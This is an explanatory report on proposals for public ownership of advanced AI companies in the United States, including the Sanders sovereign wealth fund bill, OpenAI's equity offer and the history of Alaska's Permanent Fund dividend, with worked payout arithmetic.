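# What Real Experiments in Collective Ownership Imply for Publicly Owned Advanced AI

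## What would it mean for the public to own advanced AI?

When the public owns a company, people hold, through their government or as individuals, rights that would otherwise belong to private shareholders. Governments have owned railways, oil fields and power stations. In 2026 politicians and AI companies proposed extending public ownership to the firms that build the most capable AI systems, because those systems may eventually earn a large share of an economy's income.

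If the public owned half of an AI company, one group could vote the public's shares and another could receive the money. Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, for instance, seven commissioners appointed by the president would vote the shares, while Congress would decide how to spend the payouts. Owning half the shares would let the public block any resolution that needs a majority, but it would need one more vote to pass one.

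### Three rights in one share

An ordinary share combines three kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights are the rights to an asset's income and to the proceeds if it is sold. Control rights are the rights to vote, to appoint directors and to decide what the asset is used for. The third is the right to sell the stake, or at least to walk away from it.

Suppose a ferry company on an island of 1,000 people makes a profit of $1 million a year. A single private owner would have all three rights. The island could instead write a charter under which the council appoints the manager and sets the fares, every resident receives an equal dividend of $1,000, and only the regional government can approve a sale. Residents who move away lose the dividend without compensation. If the council then cuts fares until the profit halves, each resident's dividend falls to $500. Regular passengers save more on fares than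 they lose in dividends, while people who never take the ferry lose $500 a year. Residents still have the same cash-flow rights, but the council has changed what those rights are worth, which whoever holds control can usually do.

*The ownership of firms* (2018) explains that the legal scholar Henry Hansmann counts people as owners only if they have both the right to control a firm and the right to its profits. By this definition, a non-profit has no owners, because nobody may take its profits. Economists have used looser definitions. *The Internal Organization of the Cooperative Firm* (Iliopoulos and Cook, 1999) distinguishes a school that equates ownership with residual control (the right to decide whatever contracts leave open) from an older one that equates it with residual claims (the right to whatever money remains after everyone else has been paid). Both schools hold that an asset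 is best used when the same people have both rights.

The right to sell can also be separated from other ownership rights. *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, Schlager and Ostrom's study of fisheries, lists five rights that a person can hold in different combinations: to enter a resource, take things from it, manage it, exclude others, and sell or lease the rights to manage and exclude. Alaska's salmon fishers could sell their fishing permits freely but had no direct part in writing the fishing rules.

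Two recent US government deals show that financial rights and control can be largely separated. In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel announced that the government would buy 9.9 percent of its shares, take no board seat and, with limited exceptions, vote as Intel's board recommends. Two months earlier the government had obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) reports that this share lets the government appoint one director and block certain plant closures, moves of production abroad and a change of headquarters, but pays no dividends and cannot be transferred. The government therefore owns part of Intel and none of U.S. Steel if ownership means residual claims, but something closer to the reverse is true if ownership means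 control.

AI companies already divide these rights among their private holders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has five classes of share. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares on the stock market, describes them.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Stock-market investors, among others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
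| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the general vote fills three of the seven board seats, the trust fills the other four, and the largest partners, Amazon and Google, hold stakes of 14.6 percent and 13.4 percent in non-voting shares. Anthropic (2026) reported that its stock-market offering came to 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. The offering made the company publicly traded but not publicly owned, and even if one person bought every Class A share, the founders could still outvote that person on all three seats. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares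 when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so the buyer gains a vote that the partner never had.

A "public stake" in such a company could therefore mean very different things depending on the class of shares. A government that owned a fifth of the Class N shares would receive a large income but have no say in how the company is run.

### Who could hold the rights

Investors are the most familiar owners of firms, but Hansmann's *Ownership Of The Firm* also lists employees (as in law partnerships), suppliers (farm marketing cooperatives) and customers (mutual insurers and consumer-owned utilities). For AI, four possible owners matter most.

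The first is the state, which holds shares through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund run on behalf of the population. Officials vote the shares, and money from the fund goes to the state budget or to citizens as a dividend. Citizens cannot sell their part of the fund.

Each citizen could instead receive shares directly. This approach, called universal basic capital, gives people shares or other assets of their own rather than income from assets the state holds. The scheme's designers would have to decide whether people could sell their shares. That decision matters because, if shares can be sold freely, a few people can end up owning most of them again.

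Workers are not the obvious owners of an AI company. In a comment on Klein's blog post about cooperatives, *Vaguely Defined Property Rights* (2007), the economist Richard Langlois pointed out that worker-owned firms are common, but mostly in law, medicine and accounting, where skill matters a great deal and machinery very little. An AI company has highly skilled staff but also an enormous hardware bill. Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, come to roughly $900 billion by Zinner's account, far more than its employees could put up themselves. There is also an objection of principle. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) favours collective ownership of AI labs, but argues that everyone has a stake in the technology, not just the staff of particular companies. It considers the case strong for national ownership, or for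 an international institution modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

Users could own an AI company the way members own a mutual insurer. They would probably want low prices more than high profits, so little money might be left to share with people who do not use the product. They would also live in many countries, whereas a national fund pays only its own nationals.

Financially, the choice of holder might not matter much. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which AI can do all essential work. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots, and only policies that redistribute this capital or its income reduce inequality. Universal basic capital does this. So does a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, if taxes on capital fund it and it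 rises with capital income. The two policies differ mainly in who controls the capital.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give citizens. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that could take over most human work.) Basic income ranks lowest of the three because citizens can only vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies within their territory. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state is also a shareholder, and it keeps its votes and dividends even if the company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, citizens vote the shares and collect the dividends directly. The paper also places relying on the philanthropy of the rich below these three proposals, and giving every citizen a "kill switch" for some piece of the machinery above them.

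Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons to prefer public ownership over paying people cash and letting them buy shares if they want control. People may save too little or invest badly, concentrated ownership may endanger everyone else, and a large fund may be able to invest and vote more cheaply than millions of individuals can.

Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the last of these reasons counts against their own ordering, since a fund that uses its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than scattered shareholdings would. The arithmetic supports this caveat. If half of a company were divided equally among about 340 million Americans, each would have roughly one vote in 680 million. LibreTexts' *Who Owns a Firm* notes that monitoring managers is already difficult in cooperatives and mutuals with many owners. Trammell and Ho also hold that any wealth fund gives citizens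 more control than a basic income does. The Intel stake is a reason to doubt this, because a government that has promised to vote with the board still influences the company mainly through law, as it would if it held no shares. The ordering is most useful as a guide to who holds the votes. How much influence those votes carry depends on the terms of the shares and on whether anyone organises the voters.

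### Five ways shared ownership can go wrong

Whoever holds the rights, a few problems come up again and again.

- Governance capture is when politicians, officials or firms steer a collectively owned asset to their own ends. The chair of a residents' association who gives every repair job to a cousin's firm has captured it, even if the accounts add up.
- Free-riding means contributing less because the return on one's effort is shared with everyone. In a flat of six people, whoever scrubs the kitchen does all of the work for a sixth of the benefit, and so the kitchen stays dirty.
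- Insider control means that managers or current workers decide in place of the nominal owners. The members own the tennis club, but the secretary who has kept the books and written the agenda for twenty years tends to get their way.
- Selective exit is the departure of the most productive members because they earn more outside. If a band splits its fees equally, the singer the audience comes to hear has the best reason to go solo.
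- The horizon problem is underinvestment by owners whose claim on returns ends when they leave. A member of a gardening society who is moving away next year will vote against planting apple trees.

Klein, summarising the cooperative specialist Michael Cook, says the horizon problem and several related ones all arise because members cannot sell their stakes on a market. If they could, the departing gardener would vote for the apple trees, because a buyer would pay more for a place in a society with an orchard. Klein applies the argument to any organisation whose shares cannot be traded, which would include a state fund. Most citizens stay in their country for life, so their horizon is long, but the officials who run the fund for them may be thinking about the next election.

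Research on fisheries gives some reason to doubt that a market is necessary. Schlager and Ostrom found that fishers who could manage a fishing ground and exclude outsiders, but could not sell those rights, often had enough reason to invest for the long term. Iliopoulos and Cook add that insiders may be easier to control in a small cooperative than in an investor-owned firm of similar size, if the cooperative does one thing, its members want the same things, and most of their income depends on it. A whole nation receiving a modest dividend from an AI company would meet none of those conditions, so the cooperative finding offers limited reassurance.

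### What counts as lasting

The legal form of a collective arrangement, its original sharing rule, and its owners' real control are at least three separate things that can survive or fail, though people often treat them as one. Thirty years on, the island ferry company may still exist under its original charter, in which case its legal form has survived. But the council may have replaced the equal dividend with cheap fares for commuters, which would end the original sharing rule. The manager may also be choosing the council's candidates for the board, which would mean the owners have lost real control even though the charter has not changed.

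Real control is the hardest of the three to observe. *Insider Sovereignty* describes Japanese and large American companies in which legal ownership has diverged from ownership in practice. In the American companies, a small group of top managers exercises the control rights. A share register would not show this. A better test is whether the owners have ever overruled the managers, removed a director or stopped a sale.

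We also need to know who changed a sharing rule to understand what the change means. If the islanders voted to give up the dividend, they were exercising control, but if the council dropped it over their objections, they lost both the money and control. The three meanings should be kept separate because owners may still control an arrangement after it gives up its founding rule, and the rule may stay on paper long after they have stopped deciding anything.

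Famous survivors alone are a poor guide to any of this. Imagine that 40 countries set up public funds, 30 of them with a strict limit on spending. Fifty years later, three of the 30 funds with a limit survive, and one of the ten without. The survival rate is 10 percent in both groups, so the limit made no difference. But someone who studied only the four survivors would see that three had a limit, and might conclude that limits keep funds alive. Avoiding that mistake requires counting the 36 funds that failed. Real survivors may also have something else in common, such as an unusually rich oil field or an honest civil service, that other countries could not gain by adopting the same rules.

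Researchers bias the sample further by concentrating on famous successes. Langlois joked in the same comment that more people have studied Mondragon, the Basque group of worker cooperatives, than have ever worked there. A fund that closed in its fifth year has no visitors and no annual report, so finding out what rules it had takes much more work.

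## What is being proposed, and what would it pay?

In 2026 Americans debated plans for public stakes in AI that ranged from a law transferring half of every large AI company to a voluntary gift of 5 percent. If a fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, a half stake in the industry would pay each American about $1,020 a year, while a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, would pay about $6. The plans also differ widely in who would vote the shares.

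### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825) on 18 June 2026, and the Senate sent it to committee the same day. Shortly before, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he had argued that tech companies made their models out of humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, and that the resulting wealth should therefore benefit everyone. Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. Its terms are still worth examining closely because the rival plans are mostly outlines.

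Legally, the bill is an excise tax that companies pay in shares instead of cash. It applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. The threshold is based on sales, not profits, so a company that loses money could still owe the tax.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says the bill targets the largest AI companies. In *An End to AI Competition?*, the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, expects the tax to reach well beyond the leading firms. The bill's definitions support this. A manufacturer of self-driving forklifts with $201 million in sales would owe half of its shares, while a rival with $199 million would owe nothing.

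Companies could not pay with shares that already exist. Suppose a company has 100 shares. To give the Treasury half of the company, it must issue 100 new ones, which brings the total to 200. Someone who holds 10 shares used to own 10 percent of the company and now owns 5 percent. This is dilution: the fall in existing owners' percentage when a company issues new shares to someone else. If the company was worth $1,000, each share drops from $10 to $5. The company itself loses no cash, staff or equipment, so the whole cost falls on the previous shareholders. (Swedish trade unions proposed a slower version of compulsory share issues in the 1970s.)

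Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also covers every later share issue, including shares that employees receive as pay. Each time the company issued a share to someone else, it would have to give the fund another one free. For example, suppose a company is worth $200 million after the first payment, with the fund and private shareholders each owning half. If it then raises $20 million by selling new shares to an investor, it is worth $220 million, and the fund's half is worth $110 million. The investor will insist on getting shares worth the full $20 million, which leaves $90 million for the earlier private shareholders. They have lost $10 million, or half of the money raised, even though the business is doing no worse. In an industry that needs enormous sums for hardware, this rule would push companies towards borrowing.

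The fund's shares would also have to match the company's existing share classes, whatever its charter says. At Anthropic, for example, the fund would receive half of each of the five classes, including the Class T shares that let a trust elect four of the seven directors. The trust and the fund would have equal votes for those four seats, so neither could fill them alone.

The U.S. Senate bill would give companies that mix AI with other business 90 days to split. The AI part could not own, lend to or share directors with a non-AI business, and it could not be held by a company in another line of business. Read literally, this last rule would stop Amazon from keeping its 14.6 percent of Anthropic, though the bill does not define "held". Ninety days is very little time to divide a company like Google, which uses AI throughout its search engine.

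### Who would vote the public's half

The president would choose four of the seven commissioners from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the other three from lists submitted by the Speaker of the House. Besides a chair and vice-chair, the commission would have one member each for labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security.

Several rules would make capture harder. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Nobody could join the commission within two years of working for an AI company, and commissioners could not take a job at one for five years after leaving office. But the bill does not stagger the five-year terms, so one president could fill all seven seats at about the same time. If one party held the presidency and both chambers of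 Congress, that party's leaders would write every list.

The commission would manage the fund to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Earning a good return is not one of these goals. The commission would also appoint as many directors to each company's board as the fund's shares allow, and those directors would pursue the same five goals.

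Sanders promised in his article that the government would have equal representation on every board, but the bill guarantees no particular number of seats. The fund might well end up with more than half of them, because shareholder elections usually count only the votes cast and many small investors don't vote. A holder of exactly half the shares would therefore often win.

Directors normally owe a duty to the company and its shareholders, who can sue them for breaching it. The bill would protect the fund's directors from being sued for advancing the five goals, even if doing so cost the company money. The protection extends to decisions of the whole board, and American Action Forum notes that it would therefore also cover other directors who voted with them. Shareholders could still sue a director who took a bribe.

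If the fund's directors persuaded a board to delay a profitable model because they thought it was unsafe, investors could not sue the directors. That is much of the bill's purpose. But the same protection would cover a decision to keep a useless data centre open in a politically important state, as long as the directors could plausibly justify it as worker welfare.

The proposal also raises a competition problem. US antitrust law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, but a single commission would send directors to all the competitors. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate them. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban when every representative has the same instructions. The objection is serious because a safety rule that the commission pushed through at every company would also limit how those companies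 compete.

The commission would have to publish the votes every quarter, so outsiders could at least see them. A second disclosure rule seems to contain a drafting error. It requires an annual report on the actions of "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, but another clause bars commissioners from serving on those boards.

### Where the $1,000 would come from

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. Under the bill's percent-of-value draw, the fund could pay out a fixed percentage of its average market value each year. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of about 342 million people, before the cost of running the fund.

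Nobody would be entitled to this money. The bill describes the 5 percent as "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress would still have to pass a spending law to release it. Congress could send out cheques or spend the money on health care, education or housing, but payments of $1,020 would use up the entire 5 percent.

The fund would also need cash, but it would start with only shares. Under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell them, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Because a company pays the same dividend on every share of a class, companies would have to pay out about $700 billion in total to deliver $350 billion to the fund, with the other half going to private shareholders. Some chipmakers and cloud companies make large profits, but in June Fortune (2026) described leading AI developers as burning tens of billions of dollars a year, with Anthropic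 a partial exception.

The wording seems to let the commission sell shares. If it met the whole 5 percent that way, its stake in each company would fall from half to about 30 percent after ten years, and within the first year it would lose its guaranteed power to block a majority vote. So unless the companies paid large dividends, the public would have to choose between receiving the money and keeping its votes.

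The $7 trillion figure depends on June 2026 share prices, which the law would probably lower, because investors would pay less for a company if half of its votes were used for goals other than profit. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* notes that Sanders has also proposed a federal ban on data centres until Congress passes AI safety laws. The ban might be worth having, but it would make a $7 trillion fund less likely.

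### Who would bear a fall in value

Sanders's office also says that if AI companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". That is true of cash losses, because the government would pay nothing for the shares and shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's debts. Because the government would not be buying the shares, Fortune's complaint that a stake in cash-burning companies amounts to a bailout does not apply to this bill, though it could apply to a purchase like the Intel deal.

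But the public would own half of each company, so it would also share in its losses. If AI shares halved in value, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion and the yearly payment would drop to about $510. The draw is based on the fund's average value over a single year, which would do little to smooth the fall.

The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. Congress could still use other money, and it would have a new reason to do so if voters had come to expect a yearly payment from that company's shares.

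### OpenAI's fund and the 5 percent gift

OpenAI published its own plan two months before Sanders introduced the bill. Its policy recommendations, released on 6 April, included a "Public Wealth Fund", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The Decoder reports that the fund would give every citizen a stake in a diversified, long-term portfolio of AI companies and the wider economy. OpenAI concedes in the recommendations that the gains from AI might otherwise concentrate in a few firms like itself.

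A diversified fund would be less exposed to a crash in AI shares than Sanders's fund, but it would have fewer votes in any one AI company. Tech Policy Press called the plan's mechanisms vague, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) itself presents the ideas as early and exploratory.

A more specific offer surfaced in July from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and colleagues, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Quartz (2026). The leading American AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, would each contribute 5 percent of their equity to a government fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund. The arrangement might need an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware reported that none of the companies besides OpenAI had indicated they would take part.

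In *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America's Future?*, an opinion piece in The Fulcrum, Steven Hill values OpenAI's 5 percent at about $42.6 billion. He estimates that the total would be around $800 billion if Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta gave the same percentage. Hill also describes the plan as a "wasting trust" that the Treasury would sell off over ten years. The ten-year sale is best treated as unconfirmed, because it is hard to reconcile with the Alaskan model, which is a permanent fund.

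It would make a large difference to the payments. The table assumes 342 million recipients, no change in share prices and no running costs.

| Stake | Value | Payout each year | Per person each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of large AI companies (S. 4825) | $7 trillion | 5% of value | $1,023 |
| 5% of six companies, kept permanently | $800 billion | 5% of value | $117 |
| 5% of six companies, sold over ten years | $800 billion | A tenth of the original stake | $234, for ten years only |
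| 5% of one company worth $1.75 trillion | $87.5 billion | 5% of value | $13 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | 5% of value | $6 |

The ten-year sale would pay twice as much as the permanent fund at first, but after 20 years both would have paid the same total, and the permanent fund would still own its shares. Even the most generous version of the gift would not replace anyone's wages. The gift's main financial value to the public would be as a claim on future growth. If the six companies became ten times as valuable, a permanent fund would pay about $1,170 a year.

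### Earlier promises

The 2026 offer, a single payment of 5 percent, is much smaller than what Altman proposed in 2021. His essay *Moore's Law for Everything* described an "American Equity Fund" that would tax large companies 2.5 percent of their market value every year, payable in shares, and private land at 2.5 percent of its value, payable in cash. Every adult citizen would receive both money and shares, which Altman estimated could be worth about $13,500 a year within a decade. If a company paid by issuing new shares, its original owners would hold about 78 percent of it after ten years and half after about 27.

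In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and other researchers connected with the University of Oxford proposed a "windfall clause," in which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. One possible threshold was 1 percent of the world's output, which today would be more than $1 trillion a year. Signing would have almost no immediate cost for a company, since it would probably never owe anything. Companies would share only cash flow, and shareholders would keep all of their votes.

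### The White House talks

Semafor reports that Altman offered the Trump administration equity in OpenAI in 2025, well before the July report, and that he imagined a cross between Alaska's fund and "Trump Accounts", the government's new investment accounts for children. President Trump took up the idea publicly in June 2026. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that Trump was discussing stakes that companies would give voluntarily, whereas Sanders's Senate bill would compel them.

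The administration had several possible structures. It could hold the shares, as it does with Intel. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 government investments in companies since January 2025, worth $27 billion. The income from them goes back to the government and is not set aside for any specific use. If the government held an AI stake on the same terms, people would not receive payments from it.

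A sovereign wealth fund was a second possibility. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan one, but Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that they abandoned the broader idea that year amid concern about the national debt.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, according to a Semafor report that Newsquawk relayed. *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (White House, 2025) explains that the Treasury will put $1,000 into an account for each US citizen born from 2025 to 2028 whose parent or guardian asks for it. Families and others can add more. The accounts are a form of universal basic capital, because each child owns the assets. If OpenAI donated its 5 percent, the gift could put $1,000 into the accounts of 42.6 million children, but adults would get nothing directly.

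One channel for such gifts already exists. Before the accounts opened in July 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced that it would accept large donations of publicly traded shares for them. An AI company could not donate its shares this way until they were publicly traded.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that Anthropic supports a related idea, universal capital accounts that give priority to people whose jobs AI threatens. Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, objects that all the prominent proposals leave the equity with the government and never explain how a citizen gets paid. This is true of an Intel-style stake and partly true of S. 4825, which names direct payments but leaves the details to Congress. It is not true of the account-based plans, where each person would own something from the start.

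The talks produced few public details. In early July, *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation* (Chow, 2026) reported that the president had mentioned a contribution from AI companies without explaining its form. On 28 August, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that the White House had released no details as of July. S. 4825 was still in a U.S. Senate committee that month. According to Newsquawk, by early December Sanders had moved on to a broader appeal and was preparing to declare AI a national emergency in a Senate speech.

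### Building public models instead

Some supporters of the senator's aims would rather the government not own shares in the companies at all. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) propose separate tools for raising money and for influencing the technology. They worry that a government with AI shares would start to favour whatever raises the share price.

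They would raise money by taxing AI companies, perhaps through the electricity that data centres use. Unlike dividends, an energy tax brings in revenue even from companies that make no profit. They would gain influence by having public institutions build and run their own AI models. Private companies would then have to match the public models' standards or lose customers.

Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions trained on properly licensed data using a public supercomputer. They acknowledge that it does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but rate it far higher on transparency and compliance with European rules. A school or a tax office might accept a weaker model in return for those qualities, but a software company that wants the best coding model available probably would not. The public model would therefore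 put little competitive pressure on the most advanced part of the market.

The government would have complete control of a public model but no share in private AI profits, apart from taxes. It would also have to pay for the model upfront, whereas S. 4825 would give it shares for free. The two approaches are compatible, and Nathan Sanders and Schneier do not oppose a wealth fund outright.

### Public support and the courts

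The compulsory version appears to be popular. Schena reports that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June 2026 thought the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. He does not name the pollster, and the question as he gives it includes no costs. People might have answered differently if told that their own retirement savings could lose value. The result is better evidence that people like the principle than that they would still support S. 4825 after a long campaign against it.

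The courts could be a bigger obstacle than public opinion. The Congressional Research Service says that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality, but does not give the grounds. One likely argument is that the law would take private property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. The government would reply that it was levying a tax. Opponents could then argue that a tax on owning shares is a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Excises are exempt from this requirement, which may be why the bill is worded as an excise on AI activity. A voluntary gift would avoid most of these problems.

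The oil funds of Norway and Alaska are also a disputed precedent. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* reports an objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. DeHaven argues that Norway and Alaska saved revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas this bill would take shares from private holders. Senator Sanders answers that the public already has a claim because its writing and ideas are the raw material of AI. That may be a good moral argument for sharing the proceeds, but it does not establish that the public's contribution is worth half of each company, or that a robot manufacturer owes as much as a company that trains language models.

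### What the public already owns

Many Americans already have an indirect stake in AI through their pensions. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest public pension plans stand to gain from Anthropic's stock-market offering. Pension plans that invest in index funds are also exposed to AI. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a group of large technology companies with significant AI business, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, makes up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

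S. 4825 would dilute these holdings along with everyone else's. A teachers' pension plan with $2 billion in AI companies would be left with $1 billion. The other $1 billion, about $3 per American, would go to the national fund. Most public plans promise a fixed pension, so state and local taxpayers might have to cover part of the plan's loss.

Most people would still gain on paper. A $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,500 per person, so anyone with less than about $41,000 in AI shares, including those held through pension and index funds, would gain more than they lost. The Fulcrum reports that the wealthiest 10 percent of Americans own 93 percent of all shares, which suggests that the great majority have less than that amount. However, they could not sell their part of the fund as they could have sold their shares, and they would depend on Congress for any payments from it.

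## Why has Alaska's dividend survived, and why has it shrunk?

Alaska already has the arrangement that S. 4825 would create nationally, in which a public fund owns the assets and legislators decide how much of the income people receive. The state has paid almost every resident a dividend each year since 1982. The 2026 payment was $1,200, although a formula still in state law would have produced about $3,800. The fund had grown to $89.3 billion by April 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *The Fund*. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's savings but has never protected the dividend, which depends on an ordinary law and on voters who expect a cheque.

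### Two accounts

Alaskans created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by voting to amend the state constitution. The amendment requires the state to save at least 25 percent of its royalties, lease payments and similar income from oil and minerals. The state can invest these savings, called the principal, but cannot spend them unless two-thirds of the legislature and a majority of voters approve another amendment.

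The fund's income goes into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which legislators can spend by a simple majority. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *The Fund Structure* explains that only realised income goes into the reserve. If the fund buys shares for $100 million and they rise to $150 million, the $50 million gain reaches the reserve only when the fund sells them.

Because the principal keeps none of these realised gains, inflation slowly erodes it. Under state law, legislators are supposed to make up the loss each year from the reserve, but they can choose not to. The Alaska Senate acknowledges in *Protecting the Permanent Fund and Following the Law* that legislators made no such transfer in the budgets for 2017 to 2019. In a later budget, they transferred $4 billion, more than the law required. The constitution therefore guarantees the number of dollars in the principal,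 but not their purchasing power.

Alaskans do not vote directly on how the fund is run. The governor appoints its six trustees, two of whom also sit in the governor's cabinet. Newcomers qualify for the dividend after a full year of residence. Nobody can sell their claim, and people who move away generally lose it.

### A cheque as a defence

The dividend was the idea of Jay Hammond, who was elected governor in 1974. In 1970 the state had received $900 million for oil leases at Prudhoe Bay. Hammond (2012) recalled in *Diapering the Devil* that legislators quickly spent it on favoured projects and grants to local governments. People who benefit from a project have a strong reason to lobby for it, while the cost to every other Alaskan is too small to fight over.

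Hammond wanted to change those incentives by creating "a militant ring of dividend recipients" who would resist any spending that threatened their payments. It had to be a cheque, because an earlier programme had given people a $150 credit against their income tax and Hammond found that almost nobody remembered it. (Hammond had already proposed similar funds to a fishing district, whose voters rejected the necessary tax, and to Alaska Natives, who set up separate corporations instead.)

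Governor Hammond also wanted the dividend in the constitution. In *Open Letter To POMV Conferees* (2004), he wrote that he had tried to include it in the 1976 amendment but was "cautioned not to seek overkill". The legislature would not have passed an amendment with a dividend in it, so he settled for an ordinary law in 1980.

For about three decades, events mostly supported Hammond's theory. The next governor, Bill Sheffield, came within one vote of abolishing the dividend before deciding, by Hammond's account, that this would be political suicide. Several later governors promised to spend the fund's earnings only on dividends and protection against inflation unless voters agreed to other uses.

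Hammond's best evidence is a comparison with another state account, the Constitutional Budget Reserve, which holds money from legal settlements with oil companies. Legislators generally need a three-quarters majority to draw on it, and the law treats withdrawals as loans. They still drew it down from several billion dollars to about two billion by the early 2000s and repaid nothing. Over the same period, they used the fund's earnings reserve only for dividends and transfers to the principal, even though a simple majority could have spent it. The earnings reserve was safer despite its weaker legal protection, and an obvious explanation is that it paid for people's dividend cheques.

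The comparison is not entirely fair, because Hammond himself called the budget reserve the state's "rainy day account" in his letter, and legislators were supposed to use it when oil revenue fell. But they were supposed to repay what they took, and few voters seem to have minded that they didn't.

### Why everyone gets the same amount

Hammond's original dividend rewarded long residence. The 1980 law entitled each adult to $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959, so a person with 21 years of residence would have received $1,050. Each extra year would have made leaving more expensive, and Hammond hoped the small first payment would discourage people from moving to Alaska for the money.

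Ron and Penny Zobel, who had arrived in 1978, sued. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), with one justice dissenting. Alaska had argued that the scheme gave people a reason to stay, encouraged careful management of the fund and rewarded residents for their past contributions. The majority replied that paying people for the previous 21 years of residence could serve neither of the first two aims. It also held that rewarding past contributions was not a legitimate purpose, because the same reasoning would let a state set taxes or university fees by length of residence.

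In its argument about careful management, Alaska identified a real weakness in equal payments. Each person's share shrinks as the population grows, so current residents have a reason to demand risky investments and quick payouts before more people arrive. This is a version of the horizon problem. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that this problem might justify counting future years of residence, but left open whether Alaska could do so.

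The legislature chose equal payments instead and sent each eligible resident $1,000 in 1982. Hammond thought the ruling irrational but conceded that it had probably made the fund safer. The new law also covered children, whom the 1980 law had excluded, so many more Alaskans had a dividend to defend.

### What the formula would pay

The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* sets out the dividend formula that the legislature went on to use:

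1. Add up the fund's net income for the last five fiscal years and take 21 percent of the total. This is slightly more than one average year's income, which would be 20 percent.
2. Set aside half of the result for dividends.
3. Divide that half by the number of eligible residents.

The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation reports five-year income of $25.0 billion. The dividend formula takes 21 percent of that, or $5.25 billion, and allots half, about $2.6 billion, to dividends. Chilkat Valley News reports that a $1,000 dividend in 2025 was expected to cost $685.3 million, which implies about 685,000 recipients. Under the formula, each would have received about $3,830, close to the $3,800 that lawmakers usually cite.

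Alaska's dividend was $1,000 in 2025. The Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists $1,200 for 2026, including $200 to help with energy costs. Without that $200, the 2026 dividend would be $1,000, the same dollar amount as in 1982, when prices were far lower.

### How the formula lost its force

In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends under the usual formula. Governor Bill Walker, facing a severe budget shortfall, used a line-item veto to cut that to about $696 million. Each recipient got $1,022, roughly half of what they had expected. Overriding the veto would have required three-quarters of the legislature, and legislators did not hold an override vote.

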